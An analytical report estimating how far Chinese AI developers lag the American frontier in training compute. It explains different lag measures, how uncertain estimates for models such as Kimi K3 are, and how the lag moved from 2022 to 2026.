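Epoch AI used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in these results. It drew 1,000 samples from its list of models with replacement, so a model could appear in a sample several times or not at all, and repeated the whole procedure on each. The middle 90% of the results form the confidence interval. Each sample could lead to a different breakpoint, so the interval includes uncertainty about when the trend changed. The interval doesn't account for errors that many of the compute estimates share.

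The tie-breaking rules affected the published result. For both groups, they selected a simpler or more accurate fit that scored within 2 points of the one with the lowest BIC. The lowest-BIC line for China jumps in April 2021 and then rises 3.5-fold a year, while the line for the rest of the world bends in December 2019 and then rises 4.3-fold a year. Using China's 3.5-fold growth rate shortens the catch-up time from about two years to about a year and a half.

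Epoch AI also reported growth rates under two other choices. One used only the largest model in each group at any time, with growth measured since late 2021. The other allowed segments with as few as five models, which changed the line for the rest of the world. Applying the formula for the yearly change to all four pairs of growth rates gives:

| Fit | Growth in China | Growth elsewhere | Yearly rise in look-back lag |
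|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred fit, top 10 | 2.9× | 4.8× | 3.9 months |
| Segments of five models allowed | 2.9× | 4.4× | 3.4 months |
| Top 1 | 3.1× | 4.2× | 2.5 months |
| Lowest BIC, top 10 | 3.5× | 4.3× | 1.7 months |

China's compute grows more slowly in every row, so the finding that it was falling further behind is fairly robust. How fast it was falling behind is much less certain, since the rate in the top row is more than double the rate in the bottom row.

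### Why two years is also sixteen months

Two years of growth at 2.9-fold a year multiplies compute by 2.9², or about 8.4, so that was roughly the ratio between the two trend lines in January 2025. At 4.8-fold a year, the rest of the world had needed much less time to grow by the same factor:

look-back lag = ln 8.4 / ln 4.8 ≈ 1.36 years, or 16 months

The result is approximate because the two-year catch-up time is rounded. A catch-up time between 21 and 27 months would correspond to a look-back lag between 14 and 18 months.

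This makes "two years behind" easy to misread. In ordinary speech, a runner who is two minutes behind passes each point two minutes after the leader, which is closest to a look-back lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a post about Kimi K3, the commentator scaling01 (2026) also notes that "the gap" typically means the backward-looking one. A reader who takes the two years in that sense will think that Chinese developers in January 2025 were at the level others had reached in January 2023. On the fitted lines, they were at the level others had reached in about September 2023.

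If both growth rates had held, Chinese compute would have reached the rest of the world's January 2025 level in January 2027. Taking "two years behind" to mean that China would draw level by then is the opposite misreading, because the rest of the world's compute would have grown 23-fold (4.8²) in the meantime. The look-back lag would have grown by almost four months a year, from 16 months to 24, so "two years behind" would have become right in the ordinary sense two years after it was published.

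The confusion also affects comparisons between compute and performance. The average capability lag of seven months since 2023 is a look-back lag, because Epoch AI calculated, for each day, how long ago American models had reached the best Chinese model's score. The two-year compute gap differs from it both in what is measured and in how the lag is calculated. The 16-month compute figure is a fairer comparison, although it covers a different period and compares China with the whole rest of the world, not just the United States.

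### Using release dates instead of trend lines

Analysts can read the lag directly from model releases or compare lines fitted to them. scaling01 describes both methods for test scores, and both also work for compute. The trailing country's best model rarely matches one of the leader's exactly, so a direct reading uses the leader's nearest models below and above it. Dating the gap from the model below gives a longer estimate and dating it from the model above gives a shorter one, so the lag lies between the two. Fitted lines smooth out irregular release intervals and show whether the gap is growing, but they can hide a recent change of trend.

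scaling01 calculated a preliminary Epoch Capabilities Index score for Kimi K3 that fell between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro, which put it between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind. Fitted lines gave a look-back lag of about six months and a forecast that Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its April 2026 launch. Either six or 11 months could correctly be reported as the lag, depending on whether it means the look-back lag or the predicted time to match Mythos Preview.

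The 11 months are a projected first-match lag because they run from the leading model's release. Counted from Kimi K3's announcement in July 2026, the wait is less than eight months. The two figures differ whenever the leader's best model is already several months old when the wait starts.

Epoch AI calculated its average capability lag by repeating the comparison for every day since 2023, treating scores within one point as equal. A lag calculated this way grows by one day every day until the trailing country sets a new record, then drops. The capability lag ranged from four to 14 months, reaching 14 just as a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, in May 2024. A compute lag calculated from releases would rise and drop in the same way, so a figure for a single date can be unusually high or low depending on who released a model last.

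First-match lags have a similar problem with dates. An average taken at any given time leaves out the leading models that nobody has matched yet, which will often have the longest lags. In the example of countries A and B, the lags so far are one and two years, which average 18 months. Including the models that B will match in the next four years would raise the average to 30 months.

A first-match lag can depend on a single compute estimate. The lag for GPT-4 was 17 months if GLM-4-Plus was the first Chinese model trained with at least as much compute. If the compute figure imputed for GLM-4-Plus is about double the true value, a later model was the first match and the lag was longer than 17 months.

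### What one very large run changes

Suppose that country A's newest run is ten times larger than its trend predicts, or alternatively that country B's is. With the same growth rates as before, the measures become:

| Measure | Both on trend | A's newest run 10× larger | B's newest run 10× larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 16 | 160 | 1.6 |
| Look-back lag, from A's past levels | 2 years | 2 years | 4 months |
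| Look-back lag, from the formula | 2 years | 3.7 years | 4 months |
| Catch-up time | 4 years | 7.3 years | 8 months |
| First-match lag for A's model from last year | 3 years (projected) | 3 years (projected) | 1 year |

A very large run by the leader doesn't change when the leader passed the trailing country's current level, so the true look-back lag stays at two years. The formula gives 3.7 years because it assumes the leader reached its own current level by steady growth. An analyst who has the leader's past releases should look up when the leader passed the trailing country's level, and use the formula only with levels taken from a trend line.

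Grok-3 had this effect in 2025. Including it raises the ratio of the leaders' compute to GLM-4-Plus's from about 4 to 13. At China's 2.9-fold growth, the catch-up time then rises from 16 months to 29, and the look-back lag given by the formula rises from 11 months to more than 19. Including Grok-3 does not change the date when the leaders actually passed GLM-4-Plus's level. They did so in December 2023 with Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI estimated at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

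A very large training run by the trailing country moves every measure, and all of them except the first-match lag may overstate the change. The eight-month catch-up time in the table assumes that B's compute will keep doubling from its new, exceptional level. If the run used up chips that B had collected for years, B's next run may be smaller.

One new run has less influence on a trend fitted to dozens of models, but an extreme one can still change the slope. In 2024, Epoch AI found that compute at the worldwide frontier had grown 4.2-fold a year since about 2018 without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go programs from 2017, and 3.3-fold with them. For a ratio of 8.4, including them would raise the estimated look-back lag of Chinese language models from about 18 months to about 21.

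Trends fitted to very few models are even less reliable. From OpenAI's five main GPT models alone, Epoch AI estimated growth of 10.9-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 4.0-fold to 62.6-fold. For the same ratio of 8.4, the ends of that interval imply look-back lags of 18 months and six months. By contrast, its estimate of growth at the worldwide frontier since 2010 barely depended on how many models counted as the frontier, staying between 5.1-fold and 5.5-fold a year for every number from the top 5 to the top 20.

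### Choosing a measure

The look-back lag best measures how far behind China is now, because it uses only compute levels that both sides have already reached. It is also useful for discussing how much time the leader could lose before its lead disappeared, although a slowdown by the leader might change how fast the other side's compute grows.

Catch-up time is the better measure for someone who wants to know when Chinese developers could train a model as large as today's largest. A government might ask this if it thought models above a certain scale were dangerous. The answer is a forecast and is sensitive to how fast Chinese training compute grows. With a ratio of 8.4, the catch-up time is two years if compute grows 2.9-fold a year, about three years if it grows twofold, and about 18 months if it grows fourfold.

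First-match lags are more useful for judging whether a policy such as export controls has lengthened the delay, because each lag belongs to a particular leading model and has fixed dates. An analyst can compare the lags for models released before and after the policy began. The compute ratio is enough on its own when the length of the delay doesn't matter, such as when estimating how many more chips a Chinese company would need to repeat an American run in the same number of days.

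### Extending a trend past its data

Calculating catch-up time always requires extrapolating the Chinese trend, and forecasting how the look-back lag will change requires extrapolating both trends. Such extrapolations are sometimes accurate. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 and trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and projected growth of fourfold to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest model of March 2023 would be trained with between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 was released that month, and its training compute is estimated at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

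The test was easy to pass because the growth rates came from data that included GPT-4. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Those rates would have predicted between about 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4 lies within that range, but the top of the range is more than eight times the bottom, a factor as large as the compute gap between China and the rest of the world in January 2025.

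Extrapolating growth rates from short periods is especially risky. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) found that the median training compute of notable models grew 48-fold in 2024 but only 1.35-fold in 2025. An 8.4-fold compute gap converts to a lag of less than seven months at the first rate and about seven years at the second. The median is also the wrong basis for this conversion because it can shift when small models enter or leave the list, even if the largest training runs stay the same.

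A long and steep trend can also reverse. Erdil (2024) recounts in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the parameter counts of leading models grew about a thousandfold from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and another tenfold to GPT-4. By December 2024, the leading models were about a tenth the size of GPT-4. Extending the earlier trend to estimate their size, and from that their training compute, would have produced badly wrong estimates.

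Trends fitted to Chinese and American models can lead to opposite forecasts depending on the index used. In July 2026, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but on the Epoch Capabilities Index the fitted lines never cross.

There are reasons to doubt that the leaders' training compute can keep growing 4.8-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest runs keep growing faster than that, they must use a growing share of the world's chips or run for longer. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and it expects the largest to reach that length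 around 2027.

If the third of compute growth that comes from longer training runs is measured on a logarithmic scale, losing it would cut growth in the leaders' training compute from 4.8-fold to about 2.8-fold a year, almost exactly the rate that the January 2025 analysis found for China. The ratio of the leaders' compute to China's would then stop growing. It might shrink, because Chinese developers may have more room to lengthen their runs. DeepSeek, for example, pretrained V3 in less than two months.

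## How uncertain the lag is when laboratories disclose little

The formulas for converting a compute ratio into months also apply to errors. If a compute estimate is wrong by a factor of f, the look-back lag is off by ln f / ln g(leader) years and the catch-up time by ln f / ln g(China) years. The same error changes the catch-up time more because Chinese compute has grown more slowly.

### Confidence labels in months

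Epoch AI intends its confidence labels as 90% intervals, so the true value should lie within the stated factor for about nine models in ten. The table converts each label into months, using fivefold yearly growth for the leader and 2.9-fold for China. It also includes 2.2×, the average error of compute estimates inferred from test scores.

| Error | Label | Shift in look-back lag | Shift in catch-up time |
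|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× | none | 6 months | 9 months |
| 3× | Confident | 8 months | 12 months |
| 10× | Likely | 17 months | 26 months |
| 31× | Speculative | 26 months | 39 months |

The errors can go either way, so a Speculative estimate leaves a window of more than four years for the look-back lag.

Epoch AI can label an estimate Confident if utilization is the only value it had to guess, because utilization usually falls within a narrow range. Each label covers a model's training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and reflects the least certain of the three. If a developer reports its training compute but Epoch AI has to guess the dataset size, the label overstates the uncertainty in the compute figure.

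### Combining errors

Both countries' estimates contribute errors to the lag. If the Chinese figure is three times too low and the American figure ten times too high, the compute ratio is 30 times too high and the look-back lag is 25 months too long. Two independent errors rarely reach their limits in opposite directions at once, so the usual way to combine them is:

combined error = √(a² + b²)

Here a and b are the two errors in months. If the Chinese estimate is rated Confident and the American one Likely, the errors are 8 and 17 months, which combine to 19 months.

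The combined error comes mostly from the American developer's estimate, which has the larger error. If the Chinese developer published everything and its error disappeared, the combined error would fall only from 19 months to 17, whereas it would fall to 8 if the American developer did so instead.

Averaging over several models divides independent errors by the square root of the number of models, so an error of 17 months in each of ten models becomes about five months in their average. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the models share. If an analyst assumes 40% utilization for Chinese runs that really achieved 25%, the look-back lag comes out three and a half months too short, however many such runs the analyst includes.

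Some of the American estimates are similarly linked. Epoch AI inferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute from test scores, then used that figure as a starting point for its estimates of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, assuming that Anthropic had scaled up from the older model. An error in the first estimate probably carries over to the other two.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The company's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. The only other figure needed to estimate training compute by counting operations is the number of training tokens, which Moonshot has apparently not published. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised training details in a technical report. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (genaiassembling) and *Kimi K3* (arxiviq), two summaries of that 47-page report, give the parameter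 counts but no token total. NVIDIA (2026), which also hosts the model, lists the size of the model's text and image training data as undisclosed. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP ends in mid-2025, a year too early to include K3.

Based on other Chinese models, a plausible range for K3's training data is from 15.5 trillion tokens, as for *Kimi K2*, to about 35 trillion, as for LongCat-2.0 and Qwen3. The 60 trillion figure allows for a much larger dataset. The lag in the table starts from the 40 months between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 and the release of K3, then adjusts for the difference in their training compute, assuming that compute grows fivefold each year.

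| Assumed tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Look-back lag |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | 46 months |
| 35 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 40 months |
| 60 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 36 months |

The missing token count alone leaves a spread of about ten months. The low case is the least likely. Moonshot trained *Kimi K2.5* on about 31 trillion tokens, including those used to train Kimi K2. Even if some of those tokens were repeated, Moonshot had little reason to use half as many for a model with three times as many active parameters. Starting the range at 31 trillion tokens halves the spread to five months.

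The token count also determines whether K3 was China's largest training run. K3 took more compute than GPT-4 if Moonshot trained it on at least 34 trillion tokens. It would have needed 40 trillion to exceed ByteDance's Doubao-pro and 58 trillion to exceed GLM-4-Plus, whose compute estimate is uncertain. In the middle case, K3 was very capable but did not set a Chinese record for compute.

Before Moonshot released the weights on July 27, analysts had to guess the active parameters too. K3 selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and the same fraction of its 2.8 trillion parameters is 50 billion. A commenter on *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* allowed for other parts of the model and guessed 65 billion. Both numbers are far too low, because about half of the active parameters belong to parts that process every token. Using 50 billion would have made the look-back lag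 five to six months too long.

Finer details of the design hardly matter by comparison. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3's new way of passing information between layers adds about 4% to its training compute. That changes the estimated lag by about nine days.

Moonshot also says that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. An analyst who inferred K3's compute from its test scores by comparing it with models as efficient as Kimi K2 would therefore overestimate the compute and make the lag about seven months too short. Estimates based on counting training operations are not affected.

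None of these totals includes post-training. Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of K3, covering three kinds of task at three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to imitate them. According to genaiassembling, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes for training and evaluation. These are isolated virtual computers where the model practises tasks. The compute this took depends on how much the model wrote in each sandbox. If every sandbox held one attempt of 10,000 tokens, writing the attempts and training on them would have added about 2% to K3's pretraining compute in the middle case. With attempts of 100,000 tokens, it would have added 20%.

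### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The estimate for K3's successor is even less certain. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3, with the same 2.8 trillion parameters and no new pretraining, as the Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). Instead, the company greatly increased post-training, especially reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, but didn't say by how much. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report, and consisted mostly of benchmark gains.

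Moonshot also changed 24 of the model's 93 attention layers. In those layers, a learned component now selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each token to attend to, as Raschka describes. Training that component added another unknown amount of compute.

K3.1 Pro's training compute is at least K3's pretraining compute. If everything after pretraining added between 0% and 100% of the pretraining compute, the total is between 0.9 × 10²⁵ and 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to a range of more than 15 months in the lag. The look-back lag would have grown over those 99 days unless Moonshot added about 55% to K3's total compute.

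That extra compute may never appear in a comparison. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't count new releases built on a model already in it. The rule prevents double counting, but it dates from a time when such releases added little compute. If Epoch AI applied it to K3.1 Pro, the model would have no entry, and Moonshot's largest investment in reinforcement learning so far would leave China's compute frontier unchanged.

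### Which developers disclose what

Epoch AI grades the precision of the estimates in that list, and the grades differ sharply between the two countries. The table counts Google DeepMind's models as American.

| | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative, with a figure | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American models | 6 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Chinese models | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for 19 of the 26 American models, and none of the 19 has a high-precision estimate. The six American models with high-precision estimates come from Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Inflection.

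The Chinese row probably overstates how open Chinese developers are, because a model whose developer discloses very little may be among the 22 that Epoch AI could not rule out, which are not in the table.

The uncertainty of a compute estimate depends more on whether the developer releases its weights than on its country. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan release theirs, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B and Nvidia with Nemotron-4, and these companies have often published token counts too. Alibaba does the same for its open Qwen models, but *Kimi K3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, notes that it has historically offered its largest models only through its cloud business. Qwen3-Max therefore has only a Speculative estimate. Doubao-pro is an exception, a closed model for which Epoch AI had both a parameter count and a dataset size. K3 is also an exception, because it is open but has no token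 count.

American secrecy adds less uncertainty to the look-back lag than these grades suggest, because that lag depends on older models. If K3 trained on fewer than 34 trillion tokens, the first American model with at least as much compute was GPT-4, in March 2023. Otherwise it was Gemini Ultra, in December 2023, or an earlier model. Measured between release dates, K3's lag is therefore 31 to 40 months.

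OpenAI and Google didn't publish the sizes of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the compute estimates for both could be wrong. But Meta published the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024 and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain. Even if the other two estimates are far too high, K3 arrived two years after an American model with at least as much pretraining compute. A well-documented model can set a minimum for the lag even if it wasn't the first to reach a given level.

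The compute ratio and the catch-up time have no such safeguard, because they depend on the newest American models. The commenter who guessed K3's size also used Anthropic's prices to estimate that Claude Opus 4.8 has 650 billion active parameters and Claude Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion. The commenter guessed that Opus has four to five times as many total parameters as active ones, which would give Opus 4.8 about three trillion in total. scaling01 instead cites a remark by Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, that suggests a total of about 1.5 trillion.

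That disagreement alone changes the estimated catch-up time by months. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 on as many tokens as Moonshot used for K3, 650 billion active parameters imply a compute ratio of about 6 and a catch-up time of 21 months at China's 2.9-fold growth. Half as many parameters imply a ratio of about 3 and a catch-up time of 13 months. For Mythos 5, the commenter's figure gives a ratio of 12.5 and a catch-up time of more than 28 months. Anthropic's actual token counts could change all three results.

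### Errors that push in one direction

The errors behind Epoch AI's labels can make a lag too long or too short, whereas a bias pushes it one way.

| Source of bias | Measured lag |
|---|---|
| Large Chinese runs missing from the database | Too long |
| Large American runs missing, or listed without a compute figure | Too short |
| Reinforcement learning left out of recent Chinese estimates | Too long |
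| American developers holding finished models back for longer | Too short |

It is hard to rule out Chinese training runs that are missing from the databases. Interconnects reports secondhand accounts that Chinese laboratories have access to meaningful training compute by getting around export controls, and may devote more of it to training because they have had fewer users to serve. It adds that outsiders can measure very little of either. A large unrecorded run using this compute would make the true lag shorter than the databases imply.

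Dropping the eight American models without a compute figure removes some of the country's largest recent training runs, which lowers the compute ratio and shortens the catch-up time. It changes the look-back lag only if one of those models was the first to reach China's present level. That is unlikely for K3, because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are both older than all eight.

Leaving reinforcement learning out of every model's compute total can leave the compute ratio unchanged, but it makes the look-back lag too long. That lag compares a Chinese model from 2026 with American models from 2023, when reinforcement learning took much less compute. If reinforcement learning accounts for a third of a recent Chinese model's total, the omission makes China look about three months further behind.

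Release dates can understate the American lead if American developers hold back trained models for longer than Chinese developers do. In one documented case, Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 thinks that American developers' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the gap, and guesses that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back larger models they had already trained.

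The known biases in K3's look-back lag mostly make China look a few months further behind than it is. Missing American figures probably affect the catch-up time most, and they make China look closer than it is.

### How to report a lag

Anyone who publishes a lag should give the measure, the date of the database snapshot, the models on each side, and an interval with an explanation of what it covers. For K3, this takes three sentences:

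Kimi K3 (July 2026) had a look-back lag in pretraining compute of 31 to 40 months relative to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. This range assumes that Kimi K3 was trained on 15 to 60 trillion tokens and that the estimates for the two American models are correct. The lag was 24 months relative to Llama 3.1 405B, whose size and token count Meta published.

Nobody has put probabilities on the token counts, so the range of 31 to 40 months isn't a 90% interval. It also describes only one model, and China's look-back lag could be shorter if another Chinese developer had already completed a larger run.

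If an estimate names its models and assumptions, readers can correct it when a developer publishes a missing number. For example, if Moonshot revealed that it had trained K3 on 50 trillion tokens, K3's compute would be 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is more than GPT-4's compute, so the lag would be counted from Gemini Ultra instead and would be 31 months.

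## How the estimated lag moved from 2022 to 2026

Judging by known training runs, Chinese developers were close to the American frontier in training compute at the end of 2021, fell far behind in 2022 and 2023, came close again in 2024, and have fallen behind since. The figures for 2026 are the least reliable, because few developers in either country disclosed enough to estimate their compute.

### The largest runs of each year

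| Year | Country | Largest known run | FLOP | Basis of the estimate | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US | PaLM (April) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Published size and data | Confident |
| 2022 | China | GLM-130B (August) | 3.1 × 10²³ | Operation count | – |
| 2023 | US | Gemini Ultra (December) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and test scores | Low-precision |
| 2023 | China | Qwen-72B (November) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Operation count | – |
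| 2024 | US | Llama 3.1 405B (July) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Operation count | Confident |
| 2024 | China | GLM-4-Plus (August) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Test scores | Low-precision |
| 2025 | US | Grok 4 (July) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Assumed increase over Grok 3 | Speculative |
| 2025 | China | Qwen3-Max (September) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Partial disclosure | Speculative |
| 2026 | US | No leading model with a figure | | | |
| 2026 | China | Kimi K3 (July) | 0.9–3.7 × 10²⁵ | Operation count, tokens assumed | – |

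Rows with a dash use values calculated from developers' published figures, not Epoch AI entries. For 2022, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3.5 used slightly more compute than PaLM, but labels the estimate Speculative.

The ratio between the two countries' largest runs was 8 in 2022, 38 in 2023, 1.1 in 2024 and 33 in 2025. Calendar years exaggerate these swings. No known American run of 2024 exceeded Gemini Ultra, which Google had announced the previous December, and no known Chinese run of 2025 exceeded GLM-4-Plus. Comparing each country's largest run to date gives a steadier series:

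| Date | Chinese record | American record | Compute ratio | Look-back lag | Look-back lag without three closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | Yuan 1.0 | PaLM | 7 | 15 months | 15 months |
| End of 2023 | Qwen-72B | Gemini Ultra | 38 | 21 months | 21 months |
| End of 2024 | GLM-4-Plus | Gemini Ultra | 1.4 | 13 months | 22 months |
| End of 2025 | GLM-4-Plus | Grok 4 | 14 | 25 months | 34 months |
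| Early December 2026 | GLM-4-Plus | Grok 4 | 14 | 36 months | 36–45 months |

Each lag runs from the first American model with at least as much compute as the Chinese record. The last column leaves out GLM-4, Doubao-pro and GLM-4-Plus, three Chinese models from 2024 whose weights are not public. That column's final entry is a range because it is uncertain whether Kimi K3 took more compute than GPT-4. Epoch AI's trend lines imply a look-back lag of 16 months for January 2025, which is between the two values for the end of 2024.

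### Fast growth until late 2021, then a slowdown

Chinese developers scaled up quickly after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. In October 2021 the Chinese server maker Inspur published Yuan 1.0, a model with 245 billion parameters, and reported that training it took 4,095 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the total was 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia published the same month, took 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, only about 2.4 times as much.

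The gap may have closed for a few months. Baidu published ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with 260 billion parameters, in December 2021. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the model used as much compute as GPT-3 if Baidu trained it on 200 billion tokens, and as much as Megatron-Turing NLG if Baidu used 550 billion.

Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao's 2023 survey, *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, covered 26 large Chinese models from these years and emphasised how much the projects depended on collaboration between government, companies and universities. GLM-130B, for example, came from Tsinghua University. Its developers trained 130 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, which gives 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than Yuan 1.0 used ten months earlier.

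In Epoch AI's January 2025 regression, the growth of China's training compute slows in October 2021. The United States didn't impose its broad export controls on advanced AI chips until October 2022, so the controls can't explain why the slowdown began, though they may have prolonged it.

From Yuan 1.0 to Qwen-72B, which Alibaba released in November 2023, the Chinese record for training compute grew about 1.8-fold a year, while the American record grew more than sixfold a year between Megatron-Turing NLG and Gemini Ultra. In September 2023, half a year after GPT-4, Alibaba's largest open model was Qwen-14B. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than GPT-3 and about 1/84 of the estimate for GPT-4.

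### GPT-4-scale runs in 2024

Alibaba then scaled up fast. Its largest open models took 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in February 2024, 3.0 × 10²⁴ in June and 7.8 × 10²⁴ in September, according to Epoch AI. The September model, Qwen2.5-72B, took 31 times as much compute as Qwen-14B had a year earlier.

Epoch AI's estimates are higher for three closed models: 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Zhipu AI's January 2024 version of GLM-4, 2.5 × 10²⁵ for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for GLM-4-Plus. Epoch AI rates the first two estimates High-precision, but it inferred the third from test scores.

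GLM-4 cut the look-back lag from 21 months to 10, because its compute was well above PaLM's but below GPT-4's. By May the lag had grown back to 14 months. Doubao-pro then cut it to 5, because its estimated compute is slightly higher than GPT-4's and the next American model above it was Gemini Ultra, from December 2023. If GPT-4 took 20% more compute than Epoch AI estimates, Doubao-pro didn't pass it, and the lag stayed at 14 months.

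Doubao-pro's date is also uncertain. LLM Reference's *Doubao Pro 128K* gives May 15, 2024, but Epoch AI's compute estimate might be for a later version with a similar name. The same page lists 128 billion parameters, probably by confusion with the model's 128,000-token context window. A model of that size would have needed 33 trillion training tokens to reach Epoch AI's estimate, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

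The American record for training compute did not rise in 2024, which also helped China catch up. Several American models from that year used roughly as much compute as GPT-4 or somewhat more, but none of Epoch AI's estimates for them is higher than its estimate for Gemini Ultra.

### Smaller, more efficient models in 2025

Most leading Chinese models of 2025 were trained with less compute than Qwen2.5-72B. Epoch AI's estimates for four of them, all mixture-of-experts models, are 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2, 4.0 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, 4.4 × 10²⁴ for Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3-235B.

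Developers also improved existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that its successor V3.2, released a year later, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the original pretraining. That is an increase of about 24%, while frontier compute was growing about fivefold a year.

Moonshot AI's president, Yutong Zhang, said a shortage of compute had pushed the company towards fundamental research and efficiency. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," she said at the World Economic Forum in early 2026, as quoted in Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

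But American developers trained open models on a similar scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 2.2 × 10²⁴. The compute gap of 2025 came from very large closed American models. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, both released in February, each took more than 100 times as much compute as Kimi K2.

Even in the United States, the newest flagship model didn't always use the most training compute. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, about a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 used an estimated 4.4 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, which was released a month later, while Grok 4 used an estimated 33 times as much as Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI rates all three estimates Speculative.

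The only two Chinese models above 10²⁵ FLOP that year were Qwen3-Max, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ according to Epoch AI, and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10²⁵. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family* reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, so Epoch AI's figure implies about 69 billion active parameters. If the model had only 32 billion, like the similarly large Kimi K2, its compute would be 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Qwen2.5-72B's.

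### Larger runs in 2026

Chinese developers returned to larger training runs in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.9 times as much as V3 had 16 months earlier, or growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 took about as much compute as V4-Pro. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 35 trillion tokens, that model took about seven times as much compute as Kimi K2 had a year before.

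The training compute of other large models is harder to estimate. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba released the weights of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters in August 2026. If Qwen3.8-Max activates the same share of its parameters as Kimi K3, and Alibaba again used 36 trillion tokens, the rule gives 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be close to GPT-4's estimate, but the active share and the token count are both guesses.

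ByteDance could have made a larger run without outsiders knowing. It released Doubao-Seed-2.0 in February 2026 and compared the Pro version with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro (TechNode, *ByteDance releases Doubao Seed 2.0*, 2026). The announcement covered test results and prices, which aren't enough to work out training compute. ByteDance had already made one of the two largest known Chinese runs of 2024, so a new record from the company would not be surprising.

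In a mid-2026 table, Epoch AI also gave no compute figures for Qwen3.7-Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, or for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. In September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still named it as the largest known training run. American developers may well have trained larger models since. scaling01 relays a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has ten trillion parameters, and expects OpenAI, Meta and xAI's parent company to build models of that size. If the American record had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would now be about 135 times the Chinese record instead of 14 times.

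### How long it took to match particular models

The table gives first-match lags for six American models. For those that no known Chinese model has matched, it counts to early December 2026.

| American model | FLOP | First known Chinese match | First-match lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | Yuan 1.0 (October 2021) | 16 months |
| PaLM (April 2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | GLM-4 (January 2024) | 21 months |
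| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Doubao-pro (May 2024) | 14 months |
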